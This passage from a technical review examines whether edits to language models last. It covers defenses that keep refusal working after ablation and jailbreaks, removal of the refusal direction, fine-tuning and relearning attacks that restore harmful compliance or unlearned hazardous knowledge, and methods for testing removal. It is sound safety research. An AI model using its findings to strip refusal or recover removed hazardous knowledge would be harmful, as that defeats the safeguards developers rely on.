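Besides making refusal more resistant to head ablation, the training protected against some jailbreaks. One type of jailbreak prompt, found by automated search, got harmful answers from the original models 71% to 100% of the time. After the training, it succeeded at most 2% of the time in three models and 21% of the time in the fourth. Because this comparison is with the original models, some of the improvement may come from the extra safety training rather than the dropout. No benchmark score fell by more than 2.5 points,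 and the refusal rate for harmless requests rose or fell by less than 2.5 points.

*Addition by Subtraction* targets specific neurons instead. Its method, ABS-Align, ranks neurons by how differently they respond to harmful requests and to harmless ones with similar wording. It freezes the top-ranked neurons and sets the most important of them to zero. It then uses preference training to reward the model for refusing harmful requests, while gradually zeroing the rest of the top-ranked neurons. At the end, it restores them all, so the finished model has both its original safety neurons and any that formed during training.

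The researchers then searched each finished model for safety neurons again and pruned the ones they found. In a separate test, they removed the refusal direction.

| Original → trained model | Harmfulness after pruning of safety neurons (0 to 1) | Harmfulness after removal of the refusal direction (0 to 1) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 2 → 4 |
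| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 5 → 1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 4 → 4 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 3 → 1 |

Training without certain neurons thus also protected refusal against ablation of a direction, even though the training never ablated that direction. Protection was less consistent against pruning neurons chosen by a different method. The training reduced harmfulness after this pruning from 0.84 to 0.03 in Llama-3-8B but only from 0.89 to 0.44 in Qwen-3-4B. Most benchmark scores changed little, though Llama-3.2-3B lost about three points on MMLU.

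Controls on Gemma-2-2B separate the effect of the ablation from that of the extra training:

| Training of Gemma-2-2B | Harmfulness after pruning of safety neurons |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| Preference training, nothing switched off | 0.52 |
| Random neurons switched off | 0.50 |
| Safety neurons all switched off at the start | 0.38 |
| Safety neurons switched off gradually | 0.23 |

Switching off random neurons added almost nothing to ordinary preference training, so the benefit depended on choosing the right ones. Random head dropout succeeded without this selection because it switches off half of all heads at each step, including about half of the important ones. ABS-Align switches off only about 5% of the neurons it considers, and a random 5% would miss nearly all the important ones. The gradual schedule probably helps because a model that loses all its safety neurons at once also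 loses some general ability and has more to relearn.

### Making harmful and harmless requests harder to separate

INSEP takes a different approach and leaves every component on. Brugere and colleagues argue that earlier defenses make refusal more robust but leave harmful and harmless requests easy to tell apart in the activations, so an attacker can simply measure a new direction. Their method trains the model to reduce

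$$d = \frac{(\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{harmful}} + \sigma^2_{\text{harmless}}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of each group's activations along the refusal direction. At every step, it picks the requests that are easiest to separate and trains on those. Reducing $d$ alone could destroy refusal, so other terms in the loss reward the model for keeping its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests.

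The tests covered eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using four weight edits aimed at refusal and one prefilling attack. Under attack, harmfulness averaged 0.083 in the defended models and 0.499 in the undefended ones. The defense had small side effects in Qwen2.5-7B, the model described in most detail. It refused 6.4% of harmless requests, up from 5.1%, and its MMLU score did not fall.

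The trained models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, a harmful request originally scored higher along the refusal direction than a harmless one 99.7% of the time. After training, this fell to 48.8%, about chance level. A different direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but removing it had almost no effect on refusal. A direction can therefore separate harmful requests from harmless ones without being one the model uses to refuse.

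The protection was weaker when an attacker could measure the refusal direction at other tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B, worst-case harmfulness rose to 0.328, still far below the undefended model's 0.795. Extending the training to the last five tokens of the prompt reduced the worst case to 0.133. Brugere and colleagues did not test attacks that optimize a new direction against the trained model.

None of this seems to protect refusal against further training. When Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on harmful examples for 100 steps, the undefended model scored 0.727 for harmfulness. The models trained with INSEP and ReFAT scored 0.717 and 0.769, and the five other defenses also ended within 0.07 of the undefended model. This is one small model and one training setup, but the result might be general, because in the toy model training toward $y = 0$ lowers $a$ and $b$ together, however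 much each contributes. Xie and colleagues and *Addition by Subtraction* both exclude fine-tuning attacks from their scope.

### Learning to do without a concept

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the second half of the toy model. Researchers identify directions that represent an unwanted concept and project them out of the activations throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to fit the training data without them. Afterward, the model runs with nothing ablated. The method is meant to stop a model from learning more than its training data require, as happens in emergent misalignment.

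*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compared ablation during training with ablation after training on a related problem. Enkhbayar first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on insecure code that carried warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The model then wrote insecure code in 76.7% of tests, compared with 16.7% before fine-tuning and 83.3% after training on the same kind of code without warnings. It had apparently learned what kind of code follows a warning without learning what the warning means.

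Enkhbayar selected four sparse-autoencoder features that were unusually active when a model wrote insecure code. Clamping them to zero while the model generated text left the rate of insecure code at 88%. Fine-tuning with the same features clamped to zero reduced the rate to 0%, though performance on a coding benchmark fell by what the paper calls a modest amount.

Enkhbayar's explanation is that redundant circuits compensate during a forward pass, whereas training changes the association stored in the weights. This would fit what Rushing and Nanda found about self-repair, but the evidence is limited. It comes from one author, models with at most 3 billion parameters and a single kind of task, and the percentages in the main comparison are all consistent with a test of only 30 prompts. The 88% is hard to relate to the other rates because the features came from Gemma-2-2B, while the main comparison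 used a Llama model.

The four features may also have contributed little to the behavior. Multiplying their activity by two or five had no significant effect either. If they were unimportant, clamping them during generation would fail even without compensation, and something other than the clamp would have to explain the drop to 0%.

The training data also matter, but the account of the clamped run does not specify them. If they contained only secure code, the data could explain much of the improvement, since training on secure code without a clamp had already lowered the rate to 10%. If they contained insecure code, the clamp prevented the model from learning something that the loss directly rewarded. That would be much more surprising, because models given refusal training under ablation find other ways to produce the rewarded behavior. Repeating the fine-tuning on the same data, once without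 the clamp and once with random features clamped, would help distinguish these explanations.

### When training reroutes

ReFAT, DeepRefusal, attention-head dropout and ABS-Align all train models to refuse while some of the components usually involved in refusal are switched off. In most of the original experiments, the models learned to refuse without those components. The controls in DeepRefusal and ABS-Align make it unlikely that extra safety training alone explains this. Concept ablation fine-tuning is meant for cases where the model can fit the data without the unwanted concept, so rebuilding the concept would not lower the loss. The best explanation for both approaches is that training moves a behavior to other components when the training data reward it and those components can produce it.

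The evidence for rerouting is much stronger than the evidence that a model can learn to do without a concept. Enkhbayar's result could have several causes. Orgad and colleagues' experiments on emergent misalignment offer better support, although the researchers pruned the weights before fine-tuning but did not hold them at zero during it.

If this explanation is right, a model fine-tuned with an ablation kept on could learn to produce the unwanted behavior without the ablated components if the data contain examples of it, much as DeepRefusal's models learned to refuse without the original direction. Repeating the ablation would then have little effect, and researchers would have to search for the new mechanism. With refusal, the new mechanism was sometimes easy to find, as at $p = 0.3$, but other searches found no single direction that mattered.

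## Where in the network an edit must act to last

If training can move a behavior to new components, an edit should last longer when it removes something that the new components would also need. For factual knowledge, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, propose editing the layers where the model looks up a fact. On their account, early MLP layers add facts about an athlete, such as his sport, to the residual stream at the athlete's name. Later attention heads and MLPs extract the relevant fact, carry it to the last token and turn it into an answer. An edit to these later components leaves the fact in the residual stream, where other components may still extract it.

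A toy model shows what would follow. Let $s_i$ be how strongly the lookup stage writes athlete $i$'s sport to the stream, and $r_f$ how well the extraction stage works for questions in format $f$. The strength of the correct answer is

$$y_{i,f} = r_f\,s_i .$$

Setting $r_f$ to zero for fill-in-the-blank questions removes every athlete's sport in that format but leaves multiple-choice answers intact. All athletes share $r_f$, so retraining on half of them restores the other half too. Setting $s_i$ to zero removes one athlete's sport in every format. Each athlete has a separate $s_i$, so relearning one athlete's sport does not restore another's.

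### Locating lookup and extraction

Guo and colleagues looked for the two stages in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using two datasets. The first lists 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose sharply over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in the other two models, so they treated the MLPs in those layers as the lookup stage.

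The second dataset, CounterFact, contains facts of many kinds, with too many possible answers for such probes. They instead used path patching, which corrupts one edge between components at a time. They first corrupted each component's direct path to the output, and if this had a large effect on the answer, they assigned the component to the extraction stage. Then they corrupted the paths from each MLP to the extraction components, and assigned the MLPs whose paths had the largest effect to the lookup stage.

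Other localization methods, which Guo and colleagues call output tracing, measure only how much a component affects the final answer. The researchers tested two of them. Causal tracing corrupts the input, then restores some of the original activations to measure how much of the answer returns. Attribution patching is a faster approximation that uses gradients. The researchers expected both to favor extraction components, because these act on the output directly and serve many facts, whereas the lookup work is spread thinly over several layers.

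Their measurements support this more clearly for attribution patching than for causal tracing. For a set of 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected 60% of the parameters in the extraction MLPs and only 9% of those in the lookup stage. Causal tracing selected 30% and 36%, respectively, so it showed no preference for extraction MLPs. On the sports facts, both methods favored later layers in Gemma-7B, but causal tracing also selected some lookup layers in Gemma-2-9B.

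### How the edits held up

The researchers then fine-tuned only the selected components so that the model would name the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. The lookup, output-tracing and random selections had the same number of parameters. The researchers also trained the model to preserve other athletes' sports and its predictions on ordinary text. For the relearning test, they retrained each edited model on the correct sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half.

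Models edited with causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the forgotten sports, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup stage. Guessing among the three sports would be right about a third of the time, so the 20% is not evidence that the facts survived. Lookup edits also carried over better to multiple-choice questions, where models with these edits chose the new answer at a rate more than 40 percentage points higher than models edited with causal tracing or without any localization.

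The relearning results look less impressive beside simpler baselines. In an appendix, Guo and colleagues describe training every component, every MLP or a random selection as "competitive" with lookup edits in the relearning test. The test therefore gives better evidence that causal tracing is a poor guide than that the lookup stage is a uniquely good place to edit. A related experiment, which made models unlearn the sport of every basketball player, shows a similar pattern:

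| Components trained | Basketball players still identified (%) | Same players, multiple choice (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| All components | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

Training all MLPs or all components already brought accuracy on the four-option multiple-choice questions close to the 25% expected from guessing. Output tracing did far worse than either.

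The methods also differed in relearning on only one task. When the researchers edited the model to say that every athlete in one sport played golf, retraining on half of the athletes fully restored the original answer for the other half, whichever components had been edited. This is expected because those athletes all share one answer. On CounterFact, at most 7% of the facts came back with any method.

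After edits based on output tracing, probes could still identify the original sport from early layers nearly 100% of the time. They did so least often after lookup edits. This also favors lookup edits, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because an edit to late layers cannot change the activations in earlier ones, and for the sports facts the researchers had defined the lookup stage as the layers where probes start to succeed.

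All of these edits fine-tune selected components rather than ablate them. Guo and colleagues also tried something closer to ablation by training a mask that set some of the weights inside the selected components to zero. For the basketball players, masks based on output tracing needed far fewer zeroed weights to eliminate correct answers in the original format, but only the lookup mask also worked on multiple-choice questions. They tested the masked models with prompts but did not retrain them, so the claim about durability remains untested for ablation.

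### When localization does not help

An earlier study had already cast doubt on causal tracing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether it shows where to edit a fact. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the tokens that name the Space Needle lowered this to 0.001. Causal tracing then restores the original activations $v$ in a few adjacent layers and measures

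$$\text{tracing effect} = p(\text{answer} \mid \text{noised subject},\, v) - p(\text{answer} \mid \text{noised subject}).$$

In GPT-J, the tracing effect at a layer barely predicted whether editing a fact there would succeed, even though a large effect suggests that the layer carries the fact. Hase and colleagues used ROME to replace 652 facts, editing each one at nine layers in turn. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, success correlated slightly negatively with the tracing effect (−0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

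These last figures leave little variation for tracing to explain. ROME achieved over 96% of the possible change at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation probably came from failures at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Across those experiments, layer choice explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

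Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override a fact stored at another, since every layer adds to the same stream. This is compatible with the case for lookup edits, because they measured whether an edit took effect, including on paraphrased questions, but not whether the old fact could return after retraining. An override might work equally well at many layers at first, yet leave the original fact recoverable from some of them. Neither study, however, supports using causal tracing to choose where to edit.

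### Knowledge in the token embeddings

If an edit has to reach the source of the information, it may have to act before the MLP layers. The embedding of a word like "Hogwarts", which is its vector before the first layer, may already connect it with Harry Potter. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, argue that unlearning methods fail partly because they edit MLPs and leave the knowledge in the embeddings untouched.

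Their method, EMBER, breaks each token's embedding $e_t$ into shared directions:

$$e_t = \sum_i Y_{i,t}\,z_i + \varepsilon_t .$$

Each $z_i$ is a direction in embedding space, $Y_{i,t}$ is how much of it token $t$ has, and $\varepsilon_t$ is whatever the sum leaves out. The method limits each direction to 1% of the tokens, which pushes it to represent something specific. To find the directions for a concept, it compares 300 sentences about the concept with 300 unrelated ones and keeps directions that belong mostly to tokens found only in the first set. A language model then checks that those tokens fit the concept. Finally, EMBER subtracts the chosen directions from the affected embeddings:

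$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F} Y_{i,t}\,z_i ,$$

where $F$ is the set of chosen directions and $\delta$ sets the strength of the edit.

Suslik and colleagues tested EMBER on 18 concepts, from Harry Potter to the Second World War, mostly in combination with edits to the MLPs. One of these edits, RMU, trains the model to push its activations on unwanted text toward a random vector, and another, CRISP, trains it to suppress sparse-autoencoder features linked to the concept. A third uses directional ablation to remove concept directions from the MLP weights. The researchers then fine-tuned each edited model on a few paragraphs about the concept and asked it four-option multiple-choice questions. Before editing, Llama-3.1-8B answered 84.4% correctly.

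| Concept questions answered correctly by Llama-3.1-8B (%) | After editing | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8 | 70 |
| RMU and EMBER | 22.2 | 47 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76 |
| CRISP and EMBER | 26.9 | 52 |
| Directional ablation of MLPs and EMBER | 29.1 | 35 |

The benefit of EMBER is clearest with RMU. Accuracy after editing was almost the same with or without EMBER, but relearning recovered about half as much when EMBER had also edited the embeddings. EMBER combined with directional ablation had the smallest recovery, only about 6 points, which is one of the more encouraging results for ablation. In Gemma-2-2B, this combination also recovered about 6 points, but it started higher, at 37.7%, and ended at about 44%. CRISP with EMBER ended slightly lower in that model, at 42%.

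The direction of an edit matters, as well as which tokens it changes. EMBER alone lowered Llama's accuracy to 45.8%, while random noise of the same size applied to the same tokens lowered it only to 76.9%.

The edits changed at most 0.14% of the vocabulary, but they could damage answers containing those words. After the researchers removed the concept of Valentine's Day from Llama with directional ablation and EMBER, the model could still describe the scent of a rose, but it got stuck repeating itself when asked for a romantic movie. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 65.0 to 60.4. Directional ablation alone lowered the score further, to 58.7.

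EMBER edits only the embeddings of tokens in English text, so the concept might remain accessible in other languages. It also leaves the output matrix unchanged, because even small edits there badly damaged the generated text. Gemma uses the same vectors for input and output, so a copy of the original embeddings remains in the edited model.

### Minor components of the activations

An edit's location can also mean which directions it changes within a layer. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) splits the MLP activations of Llama-3.1-8B into principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest.

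They compared the activations before unlearning ($h_o$), after unlearning ($h_u$) and after relearning ($h_r$). Along component $v_k$, the share of the change that relearning reversed is

$$\text{recovery}_k = \frac{(h_u - h_r)\cdot v_k}{(h_u - h_o)\cdot v_k}.$$

Unlearning mainly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed over 90% of those changes. It reversed much less of the change along minor components. A simplified theory of training predicts this pattern:

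$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant. Suppose that $c\,\sigma_k^2\,T$ is 3 for a dominant component, so 95% of the change is reversed. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, the same training reverses only 3%.

Xiao and colleagues explain that dominant components carry what many texts have in common, while minor ones carry details of particular texts. This resembles the difference between $r_f$ and $s_i$ in the toy model. Retraining on some facts restores whatever they share with the other facts, but provides no information about details specific to those others.

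Minor component unlearning (MCU) removes the average activation and the top few components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so the loss acts mainly on the minor components. Its developers combined it with MLP Breaking, which trains MLP outputs away from their original direction, and with CIR, which removes dominant directions from the weight updates. They tested each model by retraining it on 80% of the forgotten facts and questioning it about the other 20%.

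| Held-out facts answered correctly after retraining (%) | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking and MCU | 52.0 | 57.5 | 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 |

The questions had four options, so the scores in the last row are close to chance. CIR produced most of the improvement, and MCU added little without it. On cybersecurity, combining CIR with SAM, a training technique that makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its weights, did even better than MCU, at 28.5%. Using CIR and MCU together did little harm to general performance, as the MMLU score stayed within 1.3 points of the original model's 65.1.

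A control supports the focus on dominant components. Excluding 32 middle-ranked components from the loss left relearned accuracy on cybersecurity at 36.9%, and excluding 32 random directions left it at 37.6%, so neither improved much on CIR alone. The number of excluded components also matters, since with only two excluded, accuracy on biology rose to 36.7%, worse than without MCU. The researchers chose how many to exclude partly by the effect on relearning, so their main results may be somewhat optimistic.

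These experiments did not involve ablation. If the theory also holds for weights edited by directional ablation, fine-tuning would restore an ablated direction faster if the activations originally varied more along it.

### Keeping the knowledge out of training

All of these edits start with a model that has already learned the unwanted material, so the editor has to find where the model stores it. Filtering the pretraining data avoids that problem. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of filtering, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025), as evidence that filtering resists fine-tuning better than unlearning after training does. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in a prompt.

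Filtering also requires a developer to label an enormous amount of text and train the model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier for hazardous biology caught 98% of the relevant text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Using it would remove over 8% of the training data. A classifier that flagged less text would keep more useful text but miss more hazardous text, which the model could then learn from.

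Gradient routing tries to make such mistakes less harmful. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, keep the unwanted text in the training data but restrict which parts of the network learn from it. If $a$ is a layer's output and $m$ is a mask chosen for the current text, training replaces the gradient by

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \;\rightarrow\; m \odot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}.$$

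The forward pass stays the same, but parts of the layer where $m$ is 0 do not learn from that text. After training, the developer deletes the parts that learned from the unwanted text.

This can work even when some of the unwanted text is unlabeled, which Cloud and colleagues attribute to absorption. Once the chosen neurons have learned from the labeled examples, they also help predict similar unlabeled text. This reduces the error on that text, so training does less to teach the rest of the network the same thing.

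The researchers tested routing followed by deletion on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, treating stories that mention forests or trees as unwanted. When only some of these stories were labeled, this method removed more of the unwanted capability than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained the models on 64 unwanted stories. When all of them were labeled, filtering was the most robust to retraining, and routing was no more robust than RMU after the researchers corrected for the damage routing did to performance on other stories. That damage grew with the amount of routed text.

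In a larger model with 700 million parameters, the researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons initially raised the loss by 1.939 on ordinary web text and by 1.687 on virology text. The researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text, then retrained it on two virology examples. The loss was still 0.182 above its original level on virology text, but only 0.032 above it on web text. This shows that the model lost knowledge selectively, though retraining on two examples is a weak test of relearning.

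### Reserving weights for biology

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version of gradient routing called selective gradient masking (SGTM). They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Different texts then trained different weights:

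| Training text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labeled as other subjects | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

The second rule trains the model to work without the reserved weights, so removing them later does less harm. At the end, the researchers set those weights to zero. This is ordinary pruning, but the training had already kept most of the biology out of the remaining weights.

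The relearning test consisted of fine-tuning all the weights on an equal mixture of biology and other text until the model predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything.

| Method | Steps until biology returned | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
| Biology articles filtered out | 325 | 85 million |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment articles filtered out too | 350 | 92 million |
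| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM took seven times as long to undo as RMU, and as long as the stricter filter. A strictly filtered model closely approximates one that never learned biology, so by this measure the pruning comes close to durable removal. Some of the resistance may come from SGTM's slightly worse general performance. Shilov and colleagues also stopped training a filtered model early so that its general loss matched SGTM's, and the two models behaved alike in the later stages of relearning.

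Training this way would need about 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same performance on general text, but a single run yields two models: one for trusted users that keeps the reserved weights, and one without them.

A separate experiment tested how much information from unlabeled material ends up in the rest of the network. The researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove Spanish, while leaving 20% of the Spanish text unlabeled. After removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary one would learn from 965,000 tokens, though it had trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. This leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. The method would suit large models well if that trend continued, but these models are tiny by current standards. All the results measure how well a model predicts text, not whether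 it could help someone do something dangerous.

### Rebuilding the model after an edit

A developer who has already trained a model can instead use distillation, which trains a new model (the student) to match the output probabilities of an edited version of the original (the teacher). In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first used distillation to test whether perfect behavior is enough to make removal last.

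One study trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, and a second on English only. It then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When both were fine-tuned on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Similar experiments with arithmetic gave the same result. Since the two copies produced nearly the same outputs, the difference must come from what remained in the bilingual model's weights.

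Most of the benefit of distillation remained when the teacher was an imperfectly edited model instead of one that had never seen Korean. Lee and colleagues applied three unlearning methods, including RMU, and distilled each resulting model into a randomly initialized student. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The improvement was smaller for RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher still answered 6.8% of the unwanted problems and only 62% of the wanted ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the best method.

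Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also developed UNDO, which damages the edited model's weights and repairs them by distillation:

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{edited}} + \alpha\beta N .$$

Here $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. Setting $\alpha = 0$ leaves the weights unchanged, while $\alpha = \beta = 1$ gives a completely new network. Greater damage made relearning slower but required more training to repair. The benefit became noticeable at $\alpha = 0.2$ for Korean but required at least 0.55 for arithmetic. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

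The results were less clear on a realistic task. Lee and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from Gemma-2-2B. UNDO slowed relearning but lowered MMLU by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. The researchers suspect they repaired the model too briefly, using text equal in size to 0.015% of its original training data.

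An ablated model could also serve as the teacher for distillation, though Lee and colleagues tested only models edited by training. Distillation would probably not transfer dormant backups that do not affect the teacher's outputs, but the student would learn to copy any behavior the ablated model still shows.

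## How to test whether a behavior was removed

Much of the evidence on whether an edit lasts comes from relearning tests, but a model that scores high after retraining may have either recovered the behavior the edit hid or learned it from scratch from the retraining data. The models that Lo and colleagues pruned may have done the latter.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that largely avoids this problem. They randomly split the facts that an edit should have removed into two sets, $T$ and $V$, then retrained the edited model on $T$ and tested it on $V$. The facts have to be independent, so that nobody could work out the answers in $V$ from those in $T$. If accuracy on $V$ rises well above guessing, the answers must still have been in the weights.

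The test approximates a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights of the trained model and $U$ the edit. The edit has removed the answer completely if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when one quantity gives no clue to the other. The World Health Organization, for example, dates from 1948. If it had instead dated from 1949, and the training text had reflected that, the weights after a successful edit should look no different.

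Deeb and Roger applied the test to Llama-3-8B, using three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and hazardous knowledge from a benchmark called WMDP. For MMLU, $T$ and $V$ covered different subjects. In each case, $T$ had 628 questions and $V$ had 157. They unlearned the facts with RMU, with gradient difference, and by training on wrong answers, keeping only edits that cost at most 5% of accuracy on other material. Their measure was

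$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the edited model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}.$$

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. The years of events remained recoverable even after an RMU edit strong enough to lower accuracy on the retained material to 25%.

The recovery rate doesn't subtract lucky guesses. If the original model scored 75% on four-option questions, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 33%. A recovery rate of 88% would then mean that the edited model had regained 82% of the original's margin over chance, which would still clearly show that the edit had failed to remove the facts.

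The results differed for invented birthdays, which the researchers had added to the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate stayed high with RMU but fell below 35% with the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on $V$ after the same retraining, so those two methods may have removed nearly all knowledge of them. Deeb and Roger warn that experiments with fine-tuned facts may therefore overstate how well an edit would work on knowledge from pretraining. But a never-taught model is easiest to build for invented facts.

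They also checked whether the test could expose facts they knew were hidden. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, then trained only the upper half to withhold some of the birthdays and give others. Accuracy on the withheld ones fell to 35%, and retraining on $T$ quickly brought it back to 83%.

A failure to recover facts is harder to interpret. Retraining on $T$ undoes whatever hides the facts in $T$, but this recovers the facts in $V$ only if the same thing hides them. An edit that hid each fact in a different part of the model could therefore pass the test without removing anything. The test also doesn't suit skills such as coding. Coding exercises all draw on much the same knowledge, so no way of splitting them would make $T$ and $V$ independent. Toxic language and refusal have the same problem.

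Independence is hard to guarantee even for facts. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 questions about fictional authors. The model was released before these authors were invented, yet its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess. An increase in accuracy on $V$ is evidence of recovery only to the extent that it exceeds the increase in a model that never learned the facts.

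The way researchers score answers can also affect whether a behavior appears to have been removed. In a multiple-choice test, they can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D or those of the full answers. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned models that had unlearned hazardous biology, accuracy returned to its original level when scored by letter. It did not when scored by full answer, particularly after unlearning with NPO. A model that can pick the right letter may still be unable to write the answer, so a thorough test would use more than one format.

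### Savings compared with a never-taught model

For skills and styles, the comparison with a never-taught model has to do most of the work. One way to express it is as savings. Let $n_{\text{edited}}$ be the amount of training that an edited model needs to reach a chosen score, and $n_{\text{naive}}$ the amount that a comparable model needs if it never had the behavior. Then

$$S = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{edited}}}{n_{\text{naive}}}.$$

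Savings of 1 would mean that the behavior returns without any training, and savings of 0 that the earlier training gives no head start. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Model | Examples needed to reach a score of 80% | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the behavior | 400 | – |
| Edit A | 40 | 0.90 |
| Edit B | 360 | 0.10 |
| Edit C | 600 | −0.50 |

Edit A mostly suppressed the behavior, while edit B came close to removing it durably. Edit C made the behavior harder to learn than it is for a naive model, which may mean the edit damaged the model. Using the strictly filtered model as the naive one, the biology figures from Shilov and colleagues give savings of 0.86 for RMU and none for SGTM.

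Deeb and Roger object to measuring relearning time because the number of steps is hard to interpret without a reliable baseline. Savings use the naive model as that baseline, which works only if it is comparable to the edited model. The two should have the same size and general ability, and each should train at its own best learning rate. Savings also vary by chance. If the naive model needed between 300 and 500 examples depending on the random seed, the savings of edit B would range from −0.20 to 0.28.

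The chosen score can matter even more. Suppose an edited model needs 5 examples to reach 50% and 300 to reach 80%, while the naive model needs 100 and 400. The savings are 0.95 at the lower score and 0.25 at the higher one. The edited model might quickly resume a familiar style of answer but have to relearn most of the content. Plotting savings against the score would show this difference, which is lost in a single number.

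Deeb and Roger also point out that some methods deliberately make fine-tuning slow. With these methods, low savings might only mean that the researchers chose poor training settings. Deeb and Roger tested one such method, RepNoise, and after an extensive search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they did by fine-tuning the original model.

### Ablating again after the behavior returns

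High savings show that something survived the edit, but not whether the old components or new ones now produce the behavior. A simple way to find out would be to repeat the original ablation on the retrained model, using the same heads, weights or direction. Let $B_{\text{abl}}$ be the behavior's score after the first ablation, $B_{\text{ft}}$ its score after fine-tuning and $B_{\text{re}}$ its score after the repeated ablation. The share of the recovery that depends on the old site is

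$$R = \frac{B_{\text{ft}} - B_{\text{re}}}{B_{\text{ft}} - B_{\text{abl}}}.$$

A value near 1 suggests regrowth, and a value near 0 suggests rerouting. Support for this test comes mainly from reasoning because there are few results, including the one Orgad mentioned in her talk.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, came close to running the test on refusal. They used directional ablation to weaken or remove the refusal direction in the weights of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on general instructions, about 0.1% of which had refusals as answers. The average refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 90% to 6% after the ablation and rose to 61% after fine-tuning. Averaged over the models, fine-tuning reversed 69% of the ablation's effect.

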